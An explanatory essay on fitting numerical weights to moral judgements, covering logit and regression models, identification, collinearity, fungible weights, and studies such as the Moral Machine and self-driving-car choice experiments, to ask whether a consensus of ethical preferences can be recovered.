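# Can a consensus of ethical preferences be recovered by fitting weights to behaviour?

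## How ethical weights are fitted to behaviour

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists sometimes study moral judgements by showing people a series of cases and recording which outcome each person favours. They then fit a statistical model that assigns a numerical weight to each feature of a case that might matter morally. If the weight on lives saved is large and the weight on age is small, the researchers may report that people care more about saving more lives than about saving younger people. They may also combine many people's weights into a single set meant to represent the whole group.

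In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished between two sets of preferences that each person has. Subjective preferences cover what the person actually wants or chooses. Ethical preferences are those the person holds as an impartial observer, who has to weigh everyone's welfare without knowing which member of society he or she will be. Someone may have a subjective preference for the lifeboat to come to her own street first, and still have an ethical preference for it to go where more people are drowning. The question is whether weights fitted to behaviour recover ethical preferences, and whether the weights of many people can yield a consensus.

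### Two rescues and a score

Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach only one of two groups in time. The groups differ in how many people the crew would save and in whether those people are young or old, and in nothing else. These two measured features are the variables. Let "lives" be the number saved, and let "young" equal 1 for a young group and 0 for an old one. A linear score multiplies each variable by its weight and adds up the results:

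score = 0.8 × lives + 0.4 × young

The score adds 0.8 for each life and a flat 0.4 if the group is young, so three old people score 2.4 and two young people score 2.0. A group's youth is therefore worth half a life (0.4 / 0.8), and on this score no difference in age makes up for an additional death.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the score has to be linear only in the variables the researcher enters. A researcher who suspects that the tenth life counts for less than the first can enter the square root of the number of lives and fit the weights in the same way.

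### From ratings and choices to weights

Studies fit ethical weights to three different kinds of behaviour: ratings of single cases, hypothetical choices between cases, and choices with real stakes.

Weights can be fitted to ratings by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the ratings and the scores the weights produce. Suppose a respondent gives 3 points out of 10 to rescuing one old person, 5 to rescuing two old people, 4 to one young person and 7 to two young people. The fitted weights are 2.5 points per person rescued and 1.5 points if they are young, added to a starting value of 0.25. Each rating then differs from its fitted score by a quarter of a point. This method assumes that the step from 3 to 4 points means as much as the step from 6 to 7, but the respondent may not have used the scale that way. Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with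 Simulation* treats picking a number from 1 to 5 on a survey as a choice among options, and a model built on that idea does not need to assume equal steps.

In a hypothetical choice the respondent sees both rescues and picks one, and nobody drowns either way. People do not always pick the same way when the case is close, so the usual model gives a probability. The logit model computes it from the difference between the two scores:

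P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If the two options have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If A saves one more life and the ages match, the difference in scores is 0.8 and the probability is 69%. With two extra lives, it is 83%. If the groups are the same size but A's is younger, the probability is 60%. It is also 60% if A saves one more life but B's group is younger, since 0.8 minus 0.4 is 0.4. For choices between two options, this formula is also called the Bradley-Terry model.

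Fitting runs this calculation in reverse, from answers to weights. If 69 out of 100 answers favour the group with one extra life, the weight on a life is the natural logarithm of 69/31, which is 0.80. When cases vary in several ways, a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. The formula is also used well beyond psychology. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which works with moral dilemmas among other material, describes it as the basis of the methods that train AI systems on human comparisons. The study's variables are numbers that a language model computes from the text of each option, and its stated aim is to predict new judgements as accurately as possible.

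When a choice has real stakes, the chooser has something to lose. A crew member who steers for the nearer, smaller group may care little about numbers, or may be afraid of the open water, so the score needs a term for the chooser's own interest. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) proposes one for decisions about money: the value of the chooser's own payoff, plus a personal weight times how far the action agrees with what the chooser thinks is right. The paper reports that this formula outperforms rivals based on social norms or on concern for other people's payoffs, but calls it only a first candidate.

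### Why anyone would fit weights to moral judgements

People can usually say whether a crew should save three old people or two young ones. They probably can't say how many old people are worth one young person, and may resent the question. If a person's answers to the first kind of question follow a pattern, the pattern is evidence of a principle that the person could not have written down. Others can check this evidence, because a fitted model has to predict answers that were not used to fit it. This is the best argument for the method, and it doesn't assume that people are confused or inarticulate. They may be able to give reasons for each decision. "They were children" is a good reason, but it doesn't specify how many old people are worth one child.

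The prediction half of the argument has some support. The Moral Machine is a web application that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks them to choose between two outcomes. By October 2017 it had collected more than 30 million responses. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) described each outcome by 18 features, including young, old and doctor, and gave each feature a weight. They used the same score and choice formula as the lifeboat example. A session has only 13 dilemmas, which is very little data for estimating 18 weights, so they assumed that individuals' weights vary around those of a group and used the group's answers to stabilize each member's estimate.

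To test the model, they fitted it to eight of each respondent's 13 judgements and predicted the other five. They repeated this with samples of 4 to 128 respondents. Accuracy rose with sample size, and the model did better than both a model that ignored differences between individuals and one that treated each respondent independently. In a separate check on 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas where the model gave each option a probability near 50%.

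The response times were not used to fit the model, so their agreement with it is some evidence in its favour. This agreement supports the model as a representation of how people resolve moral dilemmas less strongly than Kim and colleagues suggest, because any model that can distinguish close calls from easy ones should show the same pattern, however respondents reached their judgements. Predicting the five judgements was also a limited test, because they concerned further dilemmas from the same website, in the same format. Moral judgements of this sort are partly predictable from a simple formula, but how much the formula's weights mean is a separate question.

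### The arbitrary zero and the arbitrary scale

Add 10 to the score of both rescues. Every probability stays where it was, because the formula uses only the difference:

(score A + 10) − (score B + 10) = score A − score B

SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits such models, gives the general rule that adding a constant to the utility of every option leaves the choice unchanged. The zero of the scale therefore has no moral meaning, and a score of 2.4 or −1 does not show whether a rescue is right or wrong. Anything the two options share also has no effect on the choice. If the crew runs the same risk whichever way it steers in every question, the answers contain no information about the weight of that risk.

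The size of the units is arbitrary as well. Choices depend partly on things outside the score, such as a misread question, a passing mood or a consideration that nobody measured. Call all of this noise, and let a number s stand for its spread:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B) / s))

With weights of 0.8 for an extra life and 0.4 for youth, and noise of 1, the extra life contributes 0.8/1 = 0.8. Doubling both weights and the noise gives 1.6/2 = 0.8. Youth contributes 0.4 in both cases. Every choice has the same probability under the two descriptions, so no record of choices can distinguish them. Software reports a single set of weights only because the ordinary logit model fixes the noise at 1 by convention. The lecture notes *discrete choice and glm* give the same caveat, that logit models and their close relatives determine the weights only up to scale. One could equally make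 a life the unit, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and noise of 1.25. The ratio of the weights is the same in every version, with youth worth half a life.

In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification problems in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) calls a restriction such as fixing the noise at 1 a free normalisation if nothing of interest depends on it. He contrasts this with a study of what people would pay for a product, where the score is in dollars and an arbitrary scale would give the wrong amount. Fixing the noise at 1 is free when estimating one person's rate of exchange between youth and lives, but not when averaging two people's weights. If Ana's fitted weights are 0.8 and 0.4 and Ben's are 1.6 and 0.8, Ben may care twice as much about everything, or he may answer with half the noise. In either case, an average of the two sets will count him double.

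The logit model can estimate the ratio between two weights only because people answer inconsistently. A single choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so the model infers strength from frequency. The more lopsided the answers, the larger the estimated difference in scores. Suppose a respondent with no noise always picks the larger group, and picks the young when the numbers are equal. Any positive weight on youth that is smaller than the weight on a life predicts all of her answers, so youth might be worth a tenth of a life to her, or nine tenths.

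Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, infer how strong a preference is from how long people take to answer, ranking faster answers as stronger preferences. On artificial data with simulated response times, their method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit while using 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. They warn that real response times also depend on how quick the respondent is and how complicated the question is.

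### What unlimited data would settle

Econometricians call a quantity identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely. They call two accounts observationally equivalent if both predict the same data. *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020) gives the definition that statisticians roughly agree on for models with a fixed list of parameters, which is that different parameter values must produce different distributions of data. Weights of 0.8 and 0.4 with noise of 1 produce the same distribution as weights of 1.6 and 0.8 with noise of 2, so they fail this condition.

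A function of the parameters can be identifiable even when the individual parameters are not. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) defines such a function as identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent accounts. In the logit model, the ratio of the weights meets this condition, but the weight on a life meets it only once someone sets the scale of the noise.

The textbook example of the problem is an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upwards. According to Lewbel, Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that it was really a supply curve, traced out as demand shifted. The figures were sound, and more years of prices and quantities would only have estimated the same supply curve more precisely.

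Fitted weights sometimes mislead because there is too little data, in which case the remedy is to ask more questions. If 69 out of 100 answers favour the extra life, a 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. With the same share of 10,000 independent answers, it runs from about 0.76 to 0.84. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) notes that a quantity can be identified and still be hard to estimate.

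Asking more questions does not help if the model is wrong. Suppose a respondent cares about youth only as a tie-breaker, when two options save the same number of people. A linear score must give youth a single weight, and its size will depend on how many ties the researcher included. A larger sample with the same proportion of ties will estimate that weight more precisely, but the weight still won't describe how she thinks. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) lists model misspecification among the obstacles to modelling moral preferences, and gives the assumption that features add up as a popular example. It also warns that a person's first few choices can be unstable and may not match what she settles on later, so even a model of the right form can fit a preference she no longer holds. Errors like these tend to show up when a researcher compares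 the model's predictions with the respondent's answers. In the example, the model will predict that youth matters when the numbers are unequal, and her answers will show that it doesn't.

If the question can't be answered from the data, there is no mismatch to find, because observationally equivalent accounts fit equally well however many choices are recorded. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) deals with a quite different statistical problem but states the general point that more sampling under the same protocol cannot tell such accounts apart. A new kind of observation can help, as can a further assumption, such as that Ana's and Ben's choices are equally noisy. In some cases the data narrow the range of possible answers without settling on one. For example, the perfectly consistent respondent's answers show only that youth is worth somewhere between nothing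 and one life to her. Econometricians call this partial or set identification.

Preferences can still be recovered from choices under some assumptions. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers Bob a series of choices between two options. Alice must restrict the preferences Bob might have, because otherwise he could be indifferent between all options, which is consistent with any choices he makes. The main restriction they propose is mild. Whenever one option is at least as good as another, there must be options close to those two for which the preference is strict. This excludes broad regions of indifference. If some technical conditions also hold and Bob picks the option he prefers more often than not, Alice's estimate converges on a single preference as the number of questions grows. This result doesn't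 require a linear score.

This is a strong result, and general doubts about inferring what people think from their choices aren't enough to dismiss it. But Alice recovers whichever preference governs Bob's choices. She assumes that his choices follow a preference, with errors of a tolerable kind, and her experiment doesn't test whether that preference is impartial.

### What "consensus" can mean

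"Consensus" has at least three meanings, and they can conflict. Suppose three people each give every life a weight of 0.8 and answer with noise of 1. Two give youth a weight of 0.4. The third thinks the old have waited long enough, and gives youth a weight of −1.0.

If consensus means actual agreement, all three agree on favouring the larger of two groups of the same age, but they don't agree about age. If it means an average, the mean weight on youth is about −0.07, which very slightly favours the old. If it means the result of a vote, the three favour the young by two to one when the groups are equal in size. A report could present any of these as the group's consensus.

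Published papers combine weights in more than one way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* defines the social weights as a weighted average of individuals' weights, and justifies this with a theorem of Harsanyi's whose moral force is disputed. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses a vote. It fits a Bradley-Terry model with 24 weights to each country's Moral Machine answers, drops countries with too few complete scenarios or a very poor fit, and treats the remaining 137 as voters. The candidates are 100 policies, each a randomly drawn set of 24 weights, and each country ranks them by how well they match its own weights. The fit therefore reduces the answers of millions of people to 137 sets of weights before any voting rule is applied.

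Kim and colleagues estimate the centre around which the weights of a group's members scatter, and call it the group norm. In one illustration, they estimate it from the answers of 99 people in Denmark. They leave open how a machine should combine the individual weights into a decision. The model will produce a group norm for any group, however much its members' weights differ.

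## Different sets of variables that fit equally well

Anyone who fits ethical weights has to decide which variables to include. Acts that harm people are often also illegal, so a person who condemns them may be responding to the harm, the lawbreaking or both. A model that puts weight only on harm can predict her judgements about as well as one that puts weight on both. Their predictions differ noticeably only in unusual cases, such as an act that does great harm but breaks no law.

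### Harm and illegality

Suppose a respondent rates how wrong various acts are, and a researcher measures how harmful and how illegal each act is. The researcher standardises both measures, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across the acts in the study, harm and illegality have a correlation of 0.95. Here are two models of the ratings, with 0 standing for an act of average wrongness:

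Model A: wrongness = 2 × harm

Model B: wrongness = harm + illegality

Under Model A the respondent doesn't care about the law at all. Under Model B she cares about it as much as she cares about harm. The correlation between their predictions is

(1 + 0.95) / √(2 + 2 × 0.95) = 0.987

Both models give a score of 2 to an act that is harmful (+1) and illegal (+1). For an act that is harmful (+1) but legal (−1), Model A gives 2 and Model B gives 0.

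The study will contain almost no acts like the harmful legal one. The gap between an act's harm and its illegality has a standard deviation of only 0.32, and this act has a gap of 2, which is more than six standard deviations. Yet somebody may want to use the weights for just this sort of act. If a parliament legalises a harmful product, Model A predicts that the respondent will condemn its sale as much as before, while Model B predicts that she will think it no worse than average.

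This problem is called collinearity. When variables rise and fall together, their separate weights are hard to estimate precisely. If harm and illegality have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated weight is about 10 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.95²)), so the researcher needs about ten times as many ratings to reach the same precision. Suppose Model A is correct, noise accounts for half the variation in the ratings, and the respondent rates 130 acts. Model A then has an R² (the share of the variation that a model explains) of 0.50, and Model B has an R² of 0.49. The 95% confidence interval for the weight on illegality extends about 1.1 either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0 would be compatible with a true weight of 1.

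With 13,000 ratings the margin shrinks to 0.11, and the researcher can tell the models apart, so the weights are just barely identifiable. If the correlation were exactly 1, the weights would not be identifiable, because both models would fit any set of ratings equally well.

Either model will do for a researcher who only wants to predict how the respondent will rate more acts of the same kind. Their equal fit becomes a problem when someone presents the weights as what the respondent values, or applies them to acts that are harmful but legal or illegal but harmless.

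### Many weights with nearly the same fit

Least squares gives a single best set of weights, unless some variables duplicate each other exactly. Having a single answer can make the result look more definite than it is. UCLA's *How can I generate fungible regression weights*, a guide for users of statistical software, describes what happens if one accepts an R² that is 0.005 lower. With three or more variables, infinitely many sets of weights produce that lower R².

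*Fungible weights in multiple regression* (Waller, 2008) showed that, with at least three variables, any set of weights other than the best one belongs to an infinite family with the same squared error and the same R². Waller called these weights fungible because they fit equally well. Fixing the squared error and R² puts two conditions on the weights. Two weights can usually meet both conditions at only a few isolated points, so an infinite family requires a third.

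Take harm, illegality and dishonesty, and suppose that they are uncorrelated, that the best weight on each is 1, and that noise again accounts for half the variation. The best R² is 0.50. Each of these three sets of weights has an R² of 0.487:

- harm 1.2, illegality 0.8, dishonesty 1.0
- harm 1.0, illegality 1.2, dishonesty 0.8
- harm 0.8, illegality 1.0, dishonesty 1.2

Harm is the most important consideration in the first set and the least important in the last. The weights don't differ much in size, because the variables are uncorrelated. If each pair of variables had a correlation of 0.95, the same loss of fit would allow weights of 2.5 on harm, −0.5 on illegality and 1.0 on dishonesty, which would mean that breaking the law counts in an act's favour. Swapping these weights among the three variables wouldn't change the fit.

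Waller and Jones, in *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights*, give methods for finding the members of a family that point in the most different direction from the best weights. These extremes are useful to report alongside a fit. They differ from a confidence interval because, for a given loss of fit, the spread of fungible weights depends on how the variables correlate and not on the number of ratings. However, a researcher with many ratings can justify tolerating a smaller loss of fit, and a small enough tolerance will exclude all but very similar weights.

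The problem is worse when the researcher also chooses which variables to keep. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, imagines someone looking for the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. People usually take the equation with the smallest squared error, but many others will generally come within 1% of it. Breiman illustrates this with three such equations. The only variable they share appears in two of them, with coefficients of −0.6 and −13.2.

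He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a violent incident but tell very different stories about what happened. Researchers now use the term Rashomon set for all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error.

Small changes in the data or the starting weights can decide which of the equally good models a researcher publishes. Breiman warns that someone who cuts 15 variables down to 4 will very possibly get a different four if the data change slightly. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on new cases. He suggested averaging over many competing models, which can make predictions more accurate and more stable. Averaging is less helpful for listing what somebody cares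 about, because an average over equations with different variables will give a little weight to nearly every variable.

Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a modeller who faces many different but equally good models can't determine which of them generated the data. In the case of ethical weights, the respondent's moral outlook generated the data, leaving aside any non-moral causes of her answers. A good fit shows that the fitted weights are one candidate for that outlook, but the researcher needs something besides fit to favour them over the other candidates.

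### Equal weights

Psychologists had found much the same flatness in studies of expert judgement. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a handful of scores, such as a graduate student's grades from test results and peer ratings. Judges made their own predictions, and Dawes and other researchers also fitted a linear model to each judge's predictions and used it in the judge's place. Dawes and a colleague then tried weights that weren't derived from any judge. They either gave every variable the same weight or had a computer draw the weights at random, 10,000 sets for each comparison, with only the sign of each weight fixed in advance. The figures below are correlations with the actual outcome.

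| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

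Equal weights did better than regression in three of the four comparisons and clearly worse in the psychiatric one, which had 861 patients. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 observations for each variable to beat equal weights.

The result for random weights is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to read values off a fitted model. The models of the judges predicted better than the judges did, but weights drawn at random did about as well as those models or better. Most of the success came from having the right variables with the right signs, so it doesn't show that the models had captured the judges' expertise and removed the inconsistency.

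These studies had an outside fact to predict, while a study of moral judgement usually has only the respondent's own answers, but the reason for their result applies there too. Dawes describes the best weights as sitting on a "flat maximum", where moving some distance away reduces accuracy very little. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, although their weights are reversed. Howard Wainer had studied this insensitivity to weights in a 1976 paper subtitled "It don't make no nevermind". Dawes also uses an older term, "paramorphic", for a model that simulates a judge's conclusions without describing how the judge reached them.

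Dawes notes that the flatness seems to hold generally as long as the variables aren't negatively correlated. Moral dilemmas often set considerations against each other, as when the option that saves more people also breaks a promise. The correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, but drops to 0.38 when X and Y have a correlation of −0.6. It is therefore far easier to tell the two formulas apart using hard dilemmas than using acts that range from harmless to dreadful.

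People sometimes offer equal weights as a neutral compromise, and Dawes describes a city that adopted one. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them and arrived at three dimensions: how well a bullet stops a person from firing back, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. The city council accepted the bullet they recommended, which stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them.

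The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Equal weights on the three dimensions therefore worked much like a weight of one on stopping power and two on injury. If the policymakers had listed injury and harm to bystanders as a single dimension, equal weights would have given it half of the total weight instead of two thirds, so choosing the list of variables is already part of the weighting.

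### Thirty-eight principles cut to fifteen

Over and Greenberg (2025), in *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*, fitted weights to the moral judgements of 359 people in the United States. They did the study for Clearer Thinking, which makes free online tools for examining one's beliefs, and *Research Report* gives a fuller account. They wanted to start from people's judgements instead of a theory of morality, so they began with the widest list they could think of, 38 principles that might explain why someone calls an act wrong, such as dishonesty, illegality and causing physical pain. They also wrote 323 short scenarios. In one, a car kills Poe's dog, and Poe, who has heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks it for dinner.

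Each scenario then needed a score on each principle, more than 12,000 in all. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, produced most of them, with a separate prompt for each principle. When the two closely agreed, Over and Greenberg took the mean, and when they didn't, a person decided. A team of people later reviewed the scores and found that only one principle, impurity, needed changes. The prompts included examples meant to keep the principles distinct. In the prompt for abuse of power, one example was poisoning a neighbour's beloved pet, which should score 0 because the poisoner has no authority over the neighbour, even though the act is extremely immoral.

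Every participant rated about 130 of the scenarios on a slider from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral). Over and Greenberg fitted a separate linear regression to each person's ratings. They ruled out negative weights, reasoning that people may ignore a principle but don't reverse it, for example by approving of an act because it causes suffering. If a principle's weight came out at zero or below, they dropped that principle for that participant and refitted the others, repeating this until only positive weights remained.

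They then shortened the list for everyone. They removed principles that were too vague, such as the Golden Rule; that made little or no difference to predictive accuracy, such as Kant's rule about treating people as ends and not merely as means; or that rarely received a positive weight, such as physical pain. This left 15: abuse of power, authority, Christianity, dishonesty, emotional pain, harm to the vulnerable, impurity, inequality, loyalty, prejudice, property rights, social contract, social taboos, unfairness and utilitarianism. Using all 38 would have given slightly better predictions, but Over and Greenberg judged the shorter list easier to interpret and less likely to fit noise.

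With these 15 principles, the median R² was 0.47 and the mean was 0.38. The model accounted for nearly half the variation in a typical participant's ratings, but it must have done much worse for some, since the mean is below the median. Over and Greenberg held back some of each person's ratings to test the predictions. However, they chose the principles using the same participants, so the accuracy might be somewhat lower for new people.

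Some of the differences between people's weights look real. Of the 118 participants who rated the dog scenario, the 45 with positive weights on both impurity and social taboos rated it 4.2 on average, while the 15 with zero weights on both rated it 1.5. This isn't an independent test, because a strong reaction to the dog can raise a person's weight on impurity. But the gap is large, and a single set of equal weights for everybody couldn't reproduce it.

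No participant had more than 13 positive weights, and more than half had eight or fewer. Dishonesty had a positive weight for more participants than any other principle, yet 14% had a weight of zero on it. Over and Greenberg warn against concluding that one American in seven doesn't mind lying. They point out that the principles overlap, so a person may care about a principle but have a weight of zero on it because the weights on related principles already account for that concern. If most of the lies in the scenarios a participant rates are also betrayals, a positive weight on loyalty may predict her ratings so well that a weight on dishonesty wouldn't improve the predictions.

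The harm and illegality example shows roughly how often this could happen. Suppose a respondent's true weights are 1.5 on harm and 0.5 on illegality, she rates 130 acts, and the model explains about half the variation, as it did for the median participant. If the two variables have a correlation of 0.95, her estimated weight on illegality will be zero or negative nearly one time in five, compared with about one time in 450 if they were uncorrelated. When that happens, a researcher who rules out negative weights would drop illegality from the respondent's model and report that she gives it no weight.

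Barring negative weights also settles a moral question before the fitting starts. For harm, we can reasonably assume that nobody thinks better of an act because it hurts more people. The restriction is less clearly justified for authority, since some people admire an act partly because it defies those in charge. The lowest weight this model can give authority for them is zero, which would mean that authority doesn't matter to them.

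Selecting variables by how much they help prediction changes what the remaining weights mean. Suppose Model B is correct and the respondent gives harm and illegality a weight of 1 each. If the researcher drops illegality, the fitted weight on harm rises to 1.95. The model predicts almost as well as before, because harm alone accounts for 97.5% of what the two variables explained together. But the respondent now appears to care almost twice as much about harm as she actually does, and not at all about the law.

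Physical pain is probably the clearest case in the actual study. Over and Greenberg dropped it because it improved very few people's models once the other principles were included. Americans surely do object to causing physical pain, and Over and Greenberg don't suggest otherwise. But acts that cause physical pain also tend to cause distress, and they often have vulnerable victims and do more harm than good, so three of the remaining principles can take its place in the models. "Emotional pain" in a person's profile may therefore partly reflect her concern about physical pain.

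How much a principle helps prediction also depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote. A principle that matters enormously in only three of 323 scenarios will add little to average accuracy, and one that can't be told apart from similar principles in any scenario will add nothing. Over and Greenberg fitted the same ratings with a rival set of variables from Moral Foundations Theory, which explains moral intuitions by a few basic concerns such as care, loyalty and sanctity. They left out two of the theory's concerns, proportionality and honour, because their scenarios couldn't distinguish them well enough. They were also surprised to find that people with a high weight on liberty tended to be progressive. They suggest that the scenarios may have involved liberty as progressives understand it, meaning protection from domination, more than freedom from government interference. If so, the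 weight reflects how the scenarios presented liberty, and conservatives may value liberty just as highly.

The scores from the language models raise a similar difficulty. A participant's weight on unfairness measures how much her ratings rise with what GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 counted as unfair. If she cares a great deal about fairness but has a different idea of what is fair, her ratings won't follow those scores and her weight will be low. The human reviewers checked that the scores were sensible, but they couldn't check them against each participant's own view.

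The study also had little data for each person. About 130 ratings per person is fewer than nine for each of the 15 principles and fewer than four for each of the original 38. Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 doesn't transfer exactly, because it was for ordinary regression and ruling out negative weights makes a fit steadier. Still, it would be worth testing how much accuracy is lost when each participant's positive weights are all set to the same value. If the loss is very small, the study would be much better evidence of which principles help to predict a person's judgements than of how heavily she weighs each one.

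### Varying the attributes by design

A researcher can separate the effects of harm and illegality by writing scenarios in which the two vary independently. If the acts are divided equally among harmful and illegal, harmful and legal, harmless and illegal, and harmless and legal, then harm and illegality are uncorrelated. The correlation between the predictions of Model A and Model B falls from 0.987 to 0.71. With the same number of ratings, 130, the margin around each weight falls from 1.1 to about 0.34.

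This reply solves much of the problem of correlated variables. Marketing and transport researchers have long used such experiments, which they call discrete choice experiments. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) used one in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* to derive weights for a self-driving car. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students, and excluded two who failed checks on attention and consistency. Each participant answered 24 questions, choosing each time between two actions the car could take and a third option of doing nothing. The outcomes differed in six attributes, each with four levels: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, whether the victim had already lived a full life, whether the car broke the law, and harm to the environment.

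Six attributes with four levels each make 4,096 possible outcomes, so Gros and colleagues could show only a small selection. They chose it using software that searches for the questions expected to yield the most precise weights overall. This method can leave the attributes in the selection somewhat correlated, whereas an orthogonal design would have kept them statistically independent.

To keep the scenarios realistic, Gros and colleagues allowed only moderate distress or severe trauma in any scenario with serious physical harm, because people in a pilot study found it confusing to read that someone had died or been severely injured while the psychological harm was low. They also never asked participants to choose between a minor injury and a death, because they expected physical harm to outweigh everything else. The final model assumes that the car should avoid the more serious category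 of harm regardless of the other attributes, and uses fitted weights only when both options fall in the same category. So the data cannot be used to estimate how much lawbreaking or environmental damage participants would accept to turn a death into a minor injury.

When Gros and colleagues fitted the weights, 13 pairs of estimates in the model for serious harm and 30 pairs in the model for minor harm had correlations above 0.8 in size. They dropped or merged the most problematic estimates, which cut each model from more than 20 estimates to about 14. The models then correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these correlations are harmless, because the weights for two levels of the same attribute are measured from a common baseline and tend to move together. Others are harder to dismiss, such as the correlation of 0.76 in the model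 for serious harm between the estimate for a victim of external circumstances and the estimate for moderate environmental damage. Gros and colleagues consider whether participants saw a link between the two, but also allow that the correlation could be an artefact of the design. The second explanation is much more likely, because a correlation between two estimates is a sign that the questions separated them poorly, and it would arise even if participants saw no connection.

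In the same model, severe injury has a weight of +0.455 and death has a weight of −0.697. Every action in these scenarios led to one or the other, so only the difference between the two weights, 1.15, affects which action the model predicts a participant will choose. The plus sign therefore doesn't mean that people liked severe injuries. The difference can be meaningfully compared with the step from moderate distress to severe trauma, which is 0.55 on the same scale, or roughly half as much.

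Researchers who repeated the experiment with thousands of people and perfectly independent attributes would still have to work out what participants took each attribute to mean. Gros and colleagues call their attribute for age "fair innings", after the idea that everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life and that someone who has had it has a weaker claim to be saved. In scenarios with serious harm, participants were less willing to let the car hit people who had lived only part of a life than people at the end of one. They may have chosen this way because they believe in fair innings, or because a young person who dies loses more years.

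Gros and colleagues report at least one participant who was plainly thinking about the years ahead, preferring the death of someone over 80 to a child's lifetime of post-traumatic stress. The design treated age and psychological harm as separate attributes, but here age determined how long the harm would last. Other participants thought the victim's responsibility mattered less when the victim was a child, so age could change the meaning of that attribute too. (Whether a sum of separate weights can represent such a dependence is a further problem.) Even when a design varies the displayed attributes independently, participants can still draw ordinary inferences from them, and may treat youth and years of life left as almost perfectly correlated.

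Another experiment could distinguish fair innings from years of life left by stating both age and life expectancy. Participants might choose between a 25-year-old with a terminal illness and one year to live, and a healthy 70-year-old who can expect another fifteen. Fair innings favours saving the 25-year-old, while years of life left favours saving the 70-year-old. This would answer the question about age, but only because someone had already thought of the rival interpretation. Gros and colleagues asked their participants whether the six attributes completely defined the car's decision, and 19% said yes, 48% said maybe and 33% said no. Many of the additions participants suggested, such as social status and damage to the vehicle, were attributes the researchers had considered and left out for simplicity.

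### Keeping every set of weights that fits

The other reply is to keep all the sets of weights that fit about equally well and report only the conclusions on which they agree. This is a practical use of partial identification, which has a long history in economics. Chambers and colleagues mention that people who study consumer choices often work out bounds on the preferences that could explain them.

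In the harm and illegality example, suppose the researcher has established that the two weights add up to 2 but not how they divide. Call the weight on harm w, so that the weight on illegality is 2 − w, and let w be anything from 0 to 2. Model A is the case where w is 2, and Model B is the case where w is 1. If the best fit is at w = 1 and noise again accounts for about half the variation, even the two extremes have an R² within 0.013 of the best. The scores for the four kinds of act are:

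| Act | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and illegal | w + (2 − w) | always 2 |
| Harmful and legal | w − (2 − w) | −2 to 2 |
| Harmless and illegal | −w + (2 − w) | −2 to 2 |
| Harmless and legal | −w − (2 − w) | always −2 |

The data determine the scores of the first and last acts, even though a wide range of values for each weight would fit. They barely constrain the other two scores, so a harmful legal act could be as bad as the worst act in the table or as innocent as the most innocent one.

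Decision analysts use a method called robust ordinal regression to sort conclusions in this way. One option is necessarily at least as good as another if it ranks at least as high under every set of weights compatible with a person's answers, and possibly at least as good if it does so under some compatible set. Here the harmful illegal act is necessarily at least as wrong as each of the others, but the harmful legal act and the harmless illegal one have no necessary ranking. The researcher can therefore see which question to ask next. More ratings of acts that are both harmful and illegal wouldn't help, since all the compatible weights already give the same result for them. Asking the respondent to compare the harmful legal act with the harmless illegal one would help. If they say the harmful legal act is worse, w must be greater than 1, and the score for that act can't be below 0.

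How useful this approach is depends on the options. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets in the Denver case had an alternative that was better on either stopping power or the probability of harm and no worse on the other. Any weights that counted both dimensions in the right direction would have selected one of the remaining eight. The disputants could have agreed to rule out the others without agreeing on any weights, but they would still have had to choose one of the eight.

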